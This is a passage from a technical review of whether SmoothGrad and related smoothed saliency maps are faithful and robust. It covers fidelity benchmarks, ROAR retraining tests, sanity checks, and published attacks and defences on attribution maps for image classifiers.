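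The paper states the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the factor is negative for any C₁ above 1/4. The bound is therefore meaningful only below 1/4, which requires the network's response to be quite steady across the neighbourhood. Such steadiness becomes less likely as the neighbourhood grows, which is why smoothing might help at first and then do harm.

Yeh and colleagues also construct a function of two inputs, a and b, whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow bands. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b has no effect. But increasing b to 15.9 raises the output to 18. The average gradient over a wide neighbourhood is about (0.5, 0.5), which predicts this increase exactly. The raw gradient therefore misses the effect of b, unlike in the zigzag, where it exaggerates the effect of an input that hardly matters.

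### Results for infidelity and sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues measured both quantities on 50 images per dataset. In one test on MNIST, the random change replaced the digit with a noisy version of a black image. In the other tests, the change blanked out random squares, and the researchers first multiplied each map by the image. They also rescaled every map to fit as well as possible, so that its overall magnitude could not affect the infidelity.

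| Test | Sensitivity: raw gradient | Sensitivity: SmoothGrad | Infidelity: raw gradient | Infidelity: SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noisy black image | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, blanked squares | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, blanked squares | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, blanked squares | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

They conclude that SmoothGrad improves both measures for every method and dataset, but some of the gains are negligible. On ImageNet, smoothing halved sensitivity but lowered infidelity by only 4%. The map that minimises infidelity for blanked squares had an infidelity of 0.04 on ImageNet, but its sensitivity of 1.33 was the highest in the comparison. A map can therefore be much more faithful by this measure and still be less stable.

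These tests used only large random changes, which favours smoothing. With tiny changes, the raw gradient would have had almost zero infidelity.

Yeh and colleagues then varied the amount of smoothing on MNIST. Their version of SmoothGrad adds uniform noise to each pixel, up to a maximum they call the radius. As the radius grew from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity first fell and then gradually rose. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of up to 2 obscures the digit, so the eventual rise in infidelity isn't surprising. These results support moderate smoothing, but the best radius probably depends on the changes used in the test.

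They also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They trained networks on captioned pictures of birds and frogs, so that one network relied on the picture and another on the caption. Sixteen people then guessed from the maps which one each network relied on. They were right 47% of the time with raw gradients, 50% with SmoothGrad, 53% with integrated gradients and 88% with the map that minimised infidelity for blanking out one half of the image. Accuracy therefore rose as infidelity fell, but smoothing did not noticeably help, since guessing gives 50% and SmoothGrad beat the raw gradient by only one answer out of 32.

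### The trade-off between robustness and faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023) reach a less favourable conclusion in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*. They call an explanation robust if it changes little when the input is altered. They prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness, so a robust model already has robust explanations. Averaging with a kernel makes the explanations of other models strictly more robust, but may make them less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures.

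Measurements by Yeh and colleagues fit the first claim. The raw gradient's sensitivity was 0.21 in an adversarially trained MNIST network and 2.32 in an ordinary one. Because the adversarially trained network's gradient was already stable, smoothing had little to correct and lowered infidelity only from 0.36 to 0.35. In the ordinary network, smoothing lowered infidelity from 2.42 to 1.88.

The trade-off is compatible with the finding that smoothing can improve both properties, because whether it occurs depends on the size of the input change one wants to explain and on how much smoothing one has already done. For tiny changes, the raw gradient predicts the output exactly at almost every input, so any smoothing that alters it must raise infidelity. The explanation gap from the previous section likewise counts every departure from the raw gradient as a loss. For larger changes, moderate smoothing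 can lower infidelity, and only further smoothing raises it.

Tan and Tian say they were the first to introduce this trade-off, but *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* had already derived a trade-off between the accuracy and robustness of saliency maps in 2021, using a quadratic approximation of the network. It also shows that SmoothGrad maps of adversarial examples can look plausible but, by the paper's own measure, have little to do with the network's score. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) criticises SmoothGrad and similar methods for making such trade-offs implicitly, because their designers use a rule of thumb to encourage one property and rarely optimise for the balance they want.

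The same disagreement about what to measure appears in *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), which introduces MeTFA, a procedure for stabilising existing attributions. MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some methods on traditional measures but clearly raised it on new "robust" measures. The paper suggests that the unstabilised maps scored well on the traditional measures by overfitting to non-robust features. But if the network relies on those features, a map that highlights them is accurate.

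### Removing pixels with and without retraining

Goh and colleagues tested SmoothTaylor by removing pixels in order of attribution and recording how fast the class score fell. The usual objection to such tests is that the network's performance may fall just because photographs with missing pixels are unlike its training images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

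They therefore propose remove and retrain (ROAR), which works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image, using a trained network.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

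A ranking is better if the new network's accuracy is lower. Hooker and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes), which required 540 altered datasets. For comparison, they also ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network.

The main objection to ROAR is that it evaluates a new network, although the map is supposed to explain the original one. Hooker and colleagues reply that the architecture is the same, and that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is plausible but not certain, because if the original network recognises a bird species by the branches it sits on, removing the birds could still lower a new network's accuracy.

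Their own test on artificial data illustrates the problem. Each example has 16 features,

x = a z/10 + d η + ε/10,

and the label says whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features contain the signal z. The other twelve contain only noise, but most of it comes from η, which affects all 16 features. When the researchers removed these twelve features first, the accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly. After retraining, it did not fall until they began to remove the informative four. They conclude that retraining gives the right answer and that the test without retraining is misleading.

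But the formula suggests a different interpretation. A linear model can use the twelve noise features to estimate η and subtract it from the other four. The original model would then depend on the noise features, so its accuracy should fall when they are removed. A retrained model can do without them by combining the four informative features so that η cancels. Both results are correct, because the test without retraining measures what the original model depends on, while ROAR measures what a new model can learn from the remaining data.

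### SmoothGrad and its squared and variance versions

Hooker and colleagues tested SmoothGrad alongside two variants that use the same noisy copies. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the copies. In the table, the first column for each dataset shows the ROAR result with the top 90% of pixels removed, where lower is better. The second column shows the result of a reverse test that keeps only the top 10% before retraining, where higher is better.

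| Ranking | Birdsnap: top 90% removed | Birdsnap: top 10% kept | Food-101: top 90% removed | Food-101: top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1% | 37.2% | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Sobel filter | 44.3% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 69.1% |
| Raw gradient | 56.1% | 57.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 64.6% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 55.3% | 8.3% | 73.1% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 55.0% | 15.7% | 74.2% |

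Accuracy on unaltered images was 66.7% for Birdsnap and 84.5% for Food-101. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. By this measure, SmoothGrad was worse than the raw gradient, which was worse than a random ranking. The squared and variance versions of SmoothGrad were far better than a random ranking.

These variants differ from SmoothGrad in what they keep. For any pixel with derivative g,

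E[g²] = (E[g])² + Var(g).

SmoothGrad estimates E[g], the mean of a pixel's derivative g over noisy copies of the input. VarGrad estimates Var(g), and SmoothGrad-Squared estimates E[g²], which equals E[g]² + Var(g). If a pixel's derivative is 3 in half of the noisy copies and −1 in the other half, E[g] is 1, Var(g) is 4 and E[g²] is 5. If another pixel's derivative is always 1.5, E[g] is 1.5, Var(g) is 0 and E[g²] is 2.25. SmoothGrad therefore ranks the second pixel higher, while VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared rank the first one higher.

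In the zigzag, the derivative with respect to x₁ is always 1, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is 2 or −2. At σ = 0.01, SmoothGrad gives scores of 1 for x₁ and 0.018 for x₂. SmoothGrad-Squared gives 1 and 4, and VarGrad gives 0 and 4, so both rank x₂ first, as the raw gradient does. More noise doesn't change their ranking, because the square of the x₂ derivative is 4 on every slope.

At face value, the ROAR results suggest that the fluctuation SmoothGrad cancels contains information about which pixels matter. In the zigzag example, ROAR would favour SmoothGrad, because a new model trained without x₂ would perform almost as well. ROAR gives the opposite result for photographs, which is some evidence that the fluctuations in trained classifiers are not just tiny zigzags in the response to unimportant pixels.

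However, the useful information may be only in the size of the fluctuation. If a pixel's derivative swings between 2 and −2, the network responds to that pixel, but whether the derivative is 2 or −2 at a particular image may mean very little. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single gradient map made it only slightly better than random, and that the large gain came from averaging many squared maps. The results may therefore support a map of where the gradient tends to be large without supporting the raw gradient itself.

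Another possible explanation for the difference is the treatment of signs. The squared and variance versions rank pixels by magnitude, but the raw gradient and SmoothGrad were ranked with their signs, which put the pixels with the most negative derivatives at the bottom. These can matter as much as the pixels at the top. In the table, the top and bottom tenths of SmoothGrad's ranking were about equally useful to a new network (64.6% and 65.0% on Birdsnap), as one would expect if both contained influential pixels. Smilkov and colleagues discard the signs for photographs, so the ranking in this test doesn't correspond to the maps people usually look at.

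A fairer comparison would use the square of the average, which ranks pixels by the absolute value of SmoothGrad's scores. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines "SmoothGrad Squared" this way, as (E[g])², although it cites Hooker and colleagues for the method, so results for the two versions are not interchangeable. The ROAR comparison includes only the version that squares first, so it can't separate the effects of keeping the fluctuation and ignoring signs.

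Hooker and colleagues may also have used too few samples for SmoothGrad. They averaged 15 noisy copies, a number they attribute to the original SmoothGrad paper, but *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives that paper's recommendation as 50. Hooker and colleagues also note that the mean gradient was often small compared with the mean squared gradient, E[g²]. If a pixel's mean derivative is 0.1 and its standard deviation across copies is 1, an average of 15 copies has a typical error of 0.26, so most of the score is sampling error. E[g²] is much easier to estimate because squares cannot cancel.

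SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may also do well in ROAR partly because of the shape of the regions they remove. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are similar, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. Ranking pixels by a mask of the object, drawn without looking at the network, would show how much the shape contributes.

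Finally, *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as cues. This could help explain why Birdsnap accuracy was higher after removing the top 10% of SmoothGrad's pixels (65.4%) than after removing a random 10% (60.1%), which signs alone don't explain well. Unlike random positions, positions chosen using the gradient might contain information about the bird.

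The reverse test is another reason for caution. When only the top 10% of pixels remained, SmoothGrad did best of the six rankings in the table and beat SmoothGrad-Squared by about ten percentage points on both datasets. Hooker and colleagues give this test less weight because it separates the methods less clearly. They also acknowledge that accuracy can stay high after removal if other pixels contain the same information. ROAR is therefore stronger evidence that the variants find important regions than it is that SmoothGrad does not find them.

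VarGrad also fails as an attribution method on linear networks. The gradient of a linear network is the same at every input, so its variance is zero and VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero, however much the features matter. More generally, adding a linear function to any network leaves its VarGrad map unchanged. A method with this defect can still be good at locating objects, and ROAR doesn't distinguish locating objects from explaining how the network uses them.

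### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different kind of check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced some of a network's trained weights with random numbers and recomputed the saliency map. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on the learned values of those weights. According to Yeh and colleagues, Adebayo's team found that several saliency methods were insensitive to such changes.

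Yeh and colleagues ran a version of this check on a ResNet-50, randomising only the final layer. They then calculated the rank correlation between the maps before and after, where a lower correlation is better:

| Method | With signs | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.62 |
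| Map minimising infidelity for blanked squares | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Smoothing made the signed map depend slightly more on the final layer and the unsigned map, which people usually look at for photographs, slightly less. Some of the 0.62 correlation could come from the earlier layers, which kept their trained weights and could still respond to the same edges and textures, so it doesn't mean that 62% of the map is independent of the network. The maps were presumably also multiplied by the image, as in the other ImageNet tests. Multiplying two unrelated maps by the same image makes their absolute values correlated, because both become large where the image is bright.

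Passing this check is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map of fresh random numbers would differ every time and so pass perfectly. Sampling error could likewise account for part of SmoothGrad's low signed correlation. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) therefore treats sensitivity to the weights as a necessary condition for faithfulness that must be supplemented with other tests.

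### Recent benchmarks

Results from 2025 and 2026 have not settled whether smoothed attributions are faithful. SmoothGrad's lower infidelity in Satkiewicz and colleagues' ResNet-50 comparison fits the earlier finding that smoothing helps. But this comparison and the SmoothDiff benchmarks come from papers that introduced competing methods, so they were designed mainly to test whether the new method beats SmoothGrad rather than whether smoothing is faithful.

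*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studied networks trained to base their decisions on the intended parts of an image. Some training methods improved the plausibility of the networks' explanations more reliably than their fidelity. Another made the networks rely less on misleading shortcuts but lowered the fidelity of their explanations. The paper concludes that one cannot infer fidelity from plausibility or robustness and must measure it separately. This applies to SmoothGrad too, since much of the early case for it was that its maps looked better.

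Researchers who measure fidelity separately must still choose a measure. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They argue that every attribution method depends on choices such as the baseline and the distribution of perturbations, and that researchers should report these choices along with the map. For SmoothGrad, this would mean reporting the noise scale and number of samples. For an infidelity score, it would mean reporting the size and kind of change the map had to predict.

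## Experiments that manipulate attributions

Yeh and colleagues estimated an attribution map's sensitivity by trying random changes to the image. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* points out that random sampling can easily miss the worst change when an image has many thousands of pixels. An attribution attack instead searches for the worst change. It alters the image too slightly for a person to notice and keeps the network's prediction the same, but substantially changes the attribution map.

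The zigzag allows a simple version of such an attack. Moving x₂ from 0.505 to 0.515 leaves the output at 0.31 but changes the gradient from (1, 2) to (1, −2). Experiments on image classifiers test whether an attacker can do the same with a photograph, and whether smoothing prevents it.

### Early attacks

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked attribution maps for 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. They changed each pixel value by at most a small amount, such as 8 grey levels out of 255. The attacks lowered the scores of the most important pixels, moved the map's centre of mass, or raised the scores in a region of the attacker's choice. One attack moved the emphasis from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. The attacks worked on the raw gradient,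 DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, though integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

Even random changes had a large effect. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, but the maps kept their overall shape. Random noise seems to reshuffle the scores locally, whereas an attack can move the emphasis to another part of the image. SmoothGrad averages over random noise, so it may not stop an attack.

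Ghorbani and colleagues blame the maps' vulnerability on the combination of nonlinearity and many inputs. They illustrate this with a score g(w·x), where g is a smooth curve. If an attacker changes every input by ε in the most harmful direction, each component of the gradient changes by a relative amount proportional to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal in size and their squares sum to 1, this sum is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an image with 150,528 inputs. Maps for CIFAR-10 images were indeed harder to attack than maps for ImageNet images.

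However, this model can't explain why an attack changes which pixels the map highlights. Its gradient is always a multiple of w, so an attack scales every pixel's score by the same factor and leaves the pixels' ranking unchanged. To change the ranking, an attacker needs a network with several units that respond to different combinations of pixels.

### Copying another image's explanation

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the attribution map match a target of their choice. In one demonstration, the map of a manipulated photograph shows the words "this explanation was manipulated".

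Their attack adjusts an image x′ by gradient descent to minimise

‖h(x′) − h*‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h(x′) is the attribution map of the altered image, h* is the target map, g is the network's output and x is the original image. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output the same. The constant γ sets the balance between them. After each step, the attack clips the pixel values to their valid range.

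In the main experiment, Dombrowski and colleagues tested six explanation methods on a VGG-16 network, using 100 ImageNet photographs for each: the raw gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns on the backward pass. The target was the explanation map of another randomly chosen photograph, so a photograph of a dog could be given the map of a photograph of a cat.

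They measured similarity by mean squared error, correlation and the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two images. By all three measures, the manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, and the altered photographs closely resembled the originals. The predicted class did not change for any photograph, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. The attack on the raw gradient worked about as well on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. An attack on LRP also succeeded on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10.

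A user might distrust a scrambled map, but a map copied from another photograph looks as natural as any other. Users therefore can't detect this kind of attack by checking whether the map looks plausible.

### Why the attack needs a substitute for ReLU

Gradient descent moves the map towards the target using the derivative of the map with respect to the image. When the map is the raw gradient, this requires the network's second derivatives. These are zero at almost every input in a ReLU network, so the first term of the loss contributes nothing to the update.

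Suppose the attacker starts at x₂ = 0.507 in the zigzag and wants the gradient to be (1, −2). The gradient is (1, 2) throughout the strip from 0.50 to 0.51, so small steps inside the strip bring it no closer to the target. It jumps to (1, −2) at 0.51, but nothing inside the strip indicates which way to move to reach that jump.

Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. both solve this by replacing each ReLU with softplus while they search for the altered image. With β = 1,000, the slope in x₂ falls from 1.81 at 0.507 to 1.52 at 0.508, so the attacker knows to keep going. In most of their attacks, Dombrowski et al. raised β from 10 to 100 during the search, so that the softplus network gradually approached the ReLU network. Raising β gave slightly better results but was not essential. They then tested the altered image on the original ReLU network.

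A ReLU network is therefore still vulnerable despite its lack of second derivatives, which only hinders attackers who differentiate the network directly. Defences criticised in the adversarial-examples literature for "shattering" gradients have a similar weakness.

### The curvature of level sets

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attacks geometrically. A level set contains all inputs for which the network gives the same output. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to the level set through that point. If the attacker keeps the output constant, the altered image stays on the same level set, so the gradient can change direction only if the level set bends.

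Curvature measures how sharply it bends. On a circle of radius R the curvature is 1/R, so moving a distance d along the circle turns the perpendicular by d/R radians. For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

change in the gradient's direction ≤ largest curvature × distance along the level set ≤ β × C × distance along the level set.

The change in direction is measured as the difference between the two gradients after each is scaled to length 1. The constant C depends on the weights and on how small the gradient can get.

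A ReLU network's level sets consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks. In the zigzag, the level set for an output of 0.31 is a jagged line, and the gradient turns by 127 degrees at each kink. If softplus spreads this turn over a length of 0.001, the average curvature is about 2,200, compared with about 220 over a length of 0.01. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound grows without limit.

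The distance in the bound is measured along the surface. From x₂ = 0.505 to 0.515, the path along the jagged level set is about 2.2 times as long as the straight line. Two images can therefore be closer in a straight line than along the surface, and the longer path allows the gradient to change direction more between them.

The theorem shows why a smaller β should help, but its bound is too loose to guarantee that a particular map is safe. C includes products of the sizes of all the weight matrices, where a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With ten hidden layers of 100 units and weights of variance 2/100, the product is already about 3 × 10¹¹. Two vectors of length 1 differ by at most 2, so the bound is informative only over tiny distances.

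### Using softplus only for the explanation

As a remedy, Dombrowski and colleagues propose classifying the image with the ReLU network but computing its attribution map with softplus in place of ReLU. They call this β-smoothing and find that a β of around 1 works well. As they lowered β, the map of a manipulated image became less like the attacker's target and more like the original image's map. Raising the noise scale in SmoothGrad had the same effect.

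The two methods are closely related for a single unit, f(x) = max(0, w·x). Its gradient is w when the unit is on and zero when it is off. Averaging over noise ε therefore gives

E[∇f(x + ε)] = w × the probability that w·x + w·ε is positive.

Suppose the noise in the pre-activation, w·ε, follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. The probability of being below s is then 1/(1 + exp(−bs)), where a larger b means less noise. Because the distribution is symmetric, the average gradient is

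w / (1 + exp(−b w·x)),

which is exactly the gradient of softplus with β = b. The length of w matters too, because doubling the weights doubles the noise in the pre-activation and halves b. Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem therefore gives the softplus parameter as β/‖w‖, where β describes the noise in the input.

Their proof has a small gap. It uses independent logistic noise for each input feature and assumes that the noise along w is also logistic. A weighted sum of several independent logistic variables generally isn't logistic, although with many pixels of similar weight it is close to normal. SmoothGrad uses normal noise anyway, for which the match is approximate. The following table compares the two methods for w = (3, 4), σ = 0.1 and a softplus with β = 3.4. With these values of w and σ, the noise in the pre-activation has a standard deviation of 0.5.

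| Pre-activation w·x | Share of w kept by SmoothGrad | Share of w kept by softplus |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 3% |
| −0.5 | 16% | 15% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 85% |
| 1 | 98% | 97% |

The near-equivalence does not extend to deep networks. A single β for all units doesn't correspond to any single noise scale in the input, as with Satkiewicz and colleagues' soft gates. Softplus also raises each unit's output. At β = 1, a unit with a pre-activation of zero outputs 0.69 instead of 0. The next layer receives these increased values, so the function being explained can diverge from the network that made the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues claim only that the two methods give visually similar maps in deeper networks.

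### When the attacker knows about the smoothing

Undoing an attack on the raw gradient is a fairly easy test of smoothing, since the attacker never tried to fool the smoothed map. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore also attacked the smoothed maps. They ran 100 targeted attacks each on SmoothGrad and β-smoothing, for both the raw gradient and LRP. The manipulated maps resembled their targets much less than in the attacks on unsmoothed maps, although the changes to the images were similar in size or larger. SmoothGrad and β-smoothing were about equally resistant, but β-smoothing takes far less computation because it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

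These results show that smoothing makes the attack harder, but not how much harder. For most explanation methods, the attacks on β-smoothed maps ran for 500 steps or fewer, whereas most attacks on the original maps ran for 1,500. A smoother loss may take fewer steps to minimise, but a longer or better-tuned attack might have come closer to the target.

Existing theory doesn't guarantee SmoothGrad's resistance to manipulation either. The network's steepest slope gives a bound on how much SmoothGrad can change, but the bound is informative only for input changes smaller than about 2.5σ. With σ = 0.15, that limit is 0.38, while changing every value in a VGG-16 input by one grey level moves the image a distance of 1.5. The observed resistance must depend on how trained networks behave, so another kind of attack could defeat it.

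In *On Smoothed Explanations*, Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) evaluated methods that smooth the attribution map and methods that smooth the network's decision surface. They found that smoothed explanations resist mainly additive attacks, which add a small number to each pixel. A combination of additive and non-additive changes could still manipulate them.

A non-additive change alters the image in some other way, such as by warping it slightly. Such a change can look small but alter the pixel values a lot. If neighbouring values in a photograph typically differ by 0.05, shifting the whole picture by one pixel changes a VGG-16 input by about 19 in Euclidean distance, compared with only 12 for changing every value by eight grey levels. A defence that relies on the altered image being numerically close to the original is therefore weaker against warps and shifts.

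Both studies found that smoothing helps against additive attacks, the only kind Dombrowski and colleagues tried. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that smoothing can greatly increase resilience, while Ajalloeian and colleagues see important shortcomings. The latter result matters more to someone facing a real attacker, who need not use additive changes. Ajalloeian and colleagues also found that smoothed maps explained the model better than the raw gradient in some settings and worse in others.

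### Certified maps

Some researchers try to prove that no attack below a certain size can succeed. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) proved such a guarantee for a sparsified version of SmoothGrad. Sparsifying helps because it limits how much any noisy copy can contribute to the average. Suppose the highest-scoring pixels in each copy are set to 1 and the rest to 0. A pixel's average is then the share of copies in which it is 1, and Gaussian noise limits how quickly this share can change as the image moves. If a pixel is 1 in 90% of the copies, it will still be 1 in at least 78% after the image moves by half the noise's standard deviation, however steep the network is.

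The guarantee covers only small total changes. Within a distance of half σ, which is 0.075 when σ = 0.15, an attacker could change one colour value by 19 grey levels, but changing every value in a VGG-16 input by one level takes twenty times that distance. A larger σ would extend the guarantee, but the map would then describe noisier images.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends this approach to any attribution method, including black-box ones. It smooths and sparsifies the maps, then certifies the importance of each pixel against changes of limited total size. This generality is useful, but it also means that a certificate does not show whether the map describes the network. One could presumably certify the output of a Sobel filter, which does not depend on the network.

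*Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) pursues a similar guarantee for uniformly smoothed maps, which weight every point in a neighbourhood equally. Tan and Tian proved that a robust model has robust explanations, so another option is to make the network robust instead of changing the map.

### Defences during training

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* proposes smooth surface regularisation, which penalises curvature during training. The penalty is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the image. A ReLU network's scores have no useful second derivatives, but the loss does because it applies a softmax to the scores.

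With two classes, the eigenvalue is

p(1 − p) ‖w₁ − w₂‖²,

where p is the probability of one class and w₁ and w₂ are the gradients of the two class scores. Training can lower it by bringing the two gradients closer together, for example by shrinking both, or by making the network more confident. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the penalty to about a ninth even if the gradients stay the same. The formula uses only the gradients at the training image, so it contains no direct penalty on jumps at region boundaries.

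In attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the penalty nevertheless made the maps much more stable than ordinary training did on nearly every measure, for all the explanation methods tested. It worked about as well as adversarial training, and sometimes better. One of the measures was cosine distance, which ignores the overall size of a map, so smaller gradients alone don't account for the result. A competing penalty designed for integrated gradients gave the most stable maps, but training with it took longer and reduced accuracy more.

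The paper also tested smoothing without retraining, on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 networks. SmoothGrad and a version with uniform noise were more stable under attack than the raw gradient and integrated gradients on most measures, especially for ImageNet. SmoothGrad did better on small images and the uniform-noise version on large ones. Attacks on the raw gradient alone also changed integrated gradients considerably, but affected the two smoothed maps less. All these attacks ran for 50 steps, far fewer than Dombrowski and colleagues used, so the results may understate what a determined attacker could do.

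*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* discusses another defence, a training method called MMR, which pushes activation-region boundaries away from each training image. The raw gradient cannot change while an altered image stays in the original region, so no attack smaller than the distance to the boundary can succeed. Unlike SmoothGrad, MMR gives a stable map that is also the exact gradient of the network in use. But methods with such guarantees have been difficult to scale to large networks.

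### What a successful attack shows

Ghorbani and colleagues caution that a fragile map does not mean the explanation method is broken. The raw gradient correctly gives the network's sensitivity to tiny changes in the input, for both the original and the altered image. The maps differ because that sensitivity differs between the two images, so the attack reveals a property of the network.

The attack does undermine the use of one map to explain a wider neighbourhood. If a dog photograph and its altered copy look the same but have entirely different gradients, neither gradient is a good summary of how the network treats photographs of that dog, unless the network relies on different features in the two.

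The attacks don't rule out that possibility, because their loss compares the network's outputs only at the original and altered images. One could test it by blanking out the same patches in both images and comparing how far the class score falls. If the falls match, the two raw gradients can't both correctly predict the effect of large changes, and a smoothed map that is the same for both images would be preferable. If the falls differ, a map that is the same for both must be wrong for at least one of them.

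Resisting the attack is not evidence that an attribution map is faithful either. Dombrowski and colleagues count it as a success when smoothing recovers the original map. This shows that smoothing undoes the manipulation, but the original map may have been a poor explanation. A Sobel filter would pass the same test, since an imperceptible change to a photograph barely changes its edges.

A stable map can also omit the weakness that the attacker exploits. With σ = 0.01, SmoothGrad gives nearly the same map, (1, 0.018) and (1, −0.018), at the two zigzag inputs that the miniature attack connects. Neither map shows that x₂ can have the larger effect over very small steps, which someone defending the network against tiny input changes would need to know.

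### Networks with misleading gradients

An attacker who controls the network can manipulate explanations in more ways than one who can only alter an image. Dombrowski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that added a constant to every image and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it. The network's outputs, raw gradients and SmoothGrad explanations stay the same, but some other explanations change, including the gradient multiplied by the input. For example, adding 1 to a pixel with value 0.2 and gradient 3 raises its score from 0.6 to 3.6.

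An attacker could corrupt the gradient itself more directly through training. They could minimise Dombrowski and colleagues' loss over the network's weights instead of the image, to produce misleading maps on the training data while keeping the predictions unchanged. Putting the SmoothGrad map in the loss would target smoothed explanations too.

Smoothing can't prevent manipulation of attributions in general. The corner pixels of every MNIST image are black, with value zero. Adding 10 times the value of one corner pixel to any MNIST classifier's score for "2" therefore leaves its output on every MNIST image unchanged, but raises that score's gradient with respect to the pixel by 10. SmoothGrad's score for the pixel also rises by 10, whatever the noise scale, because the added term is linear and averaging doesn't change its constant gradient. An attacker could add several such terms to draw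 a pattern in the part of the attribution map that covers the black margin around the digits.

The resulting map is stable and describes the altered function correctly, since brightening the corner would raise the score. It is misleading only about how the network classifies real digits, in which the corner never varies. The random patch in Kim and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect without any attacker, because nothing in training made the network insensitive to changes there. Removing pixels by replacing them with black would not reveal the added term, because the corner is already black. A tester would have to brighten the corner and measure the change in the score.
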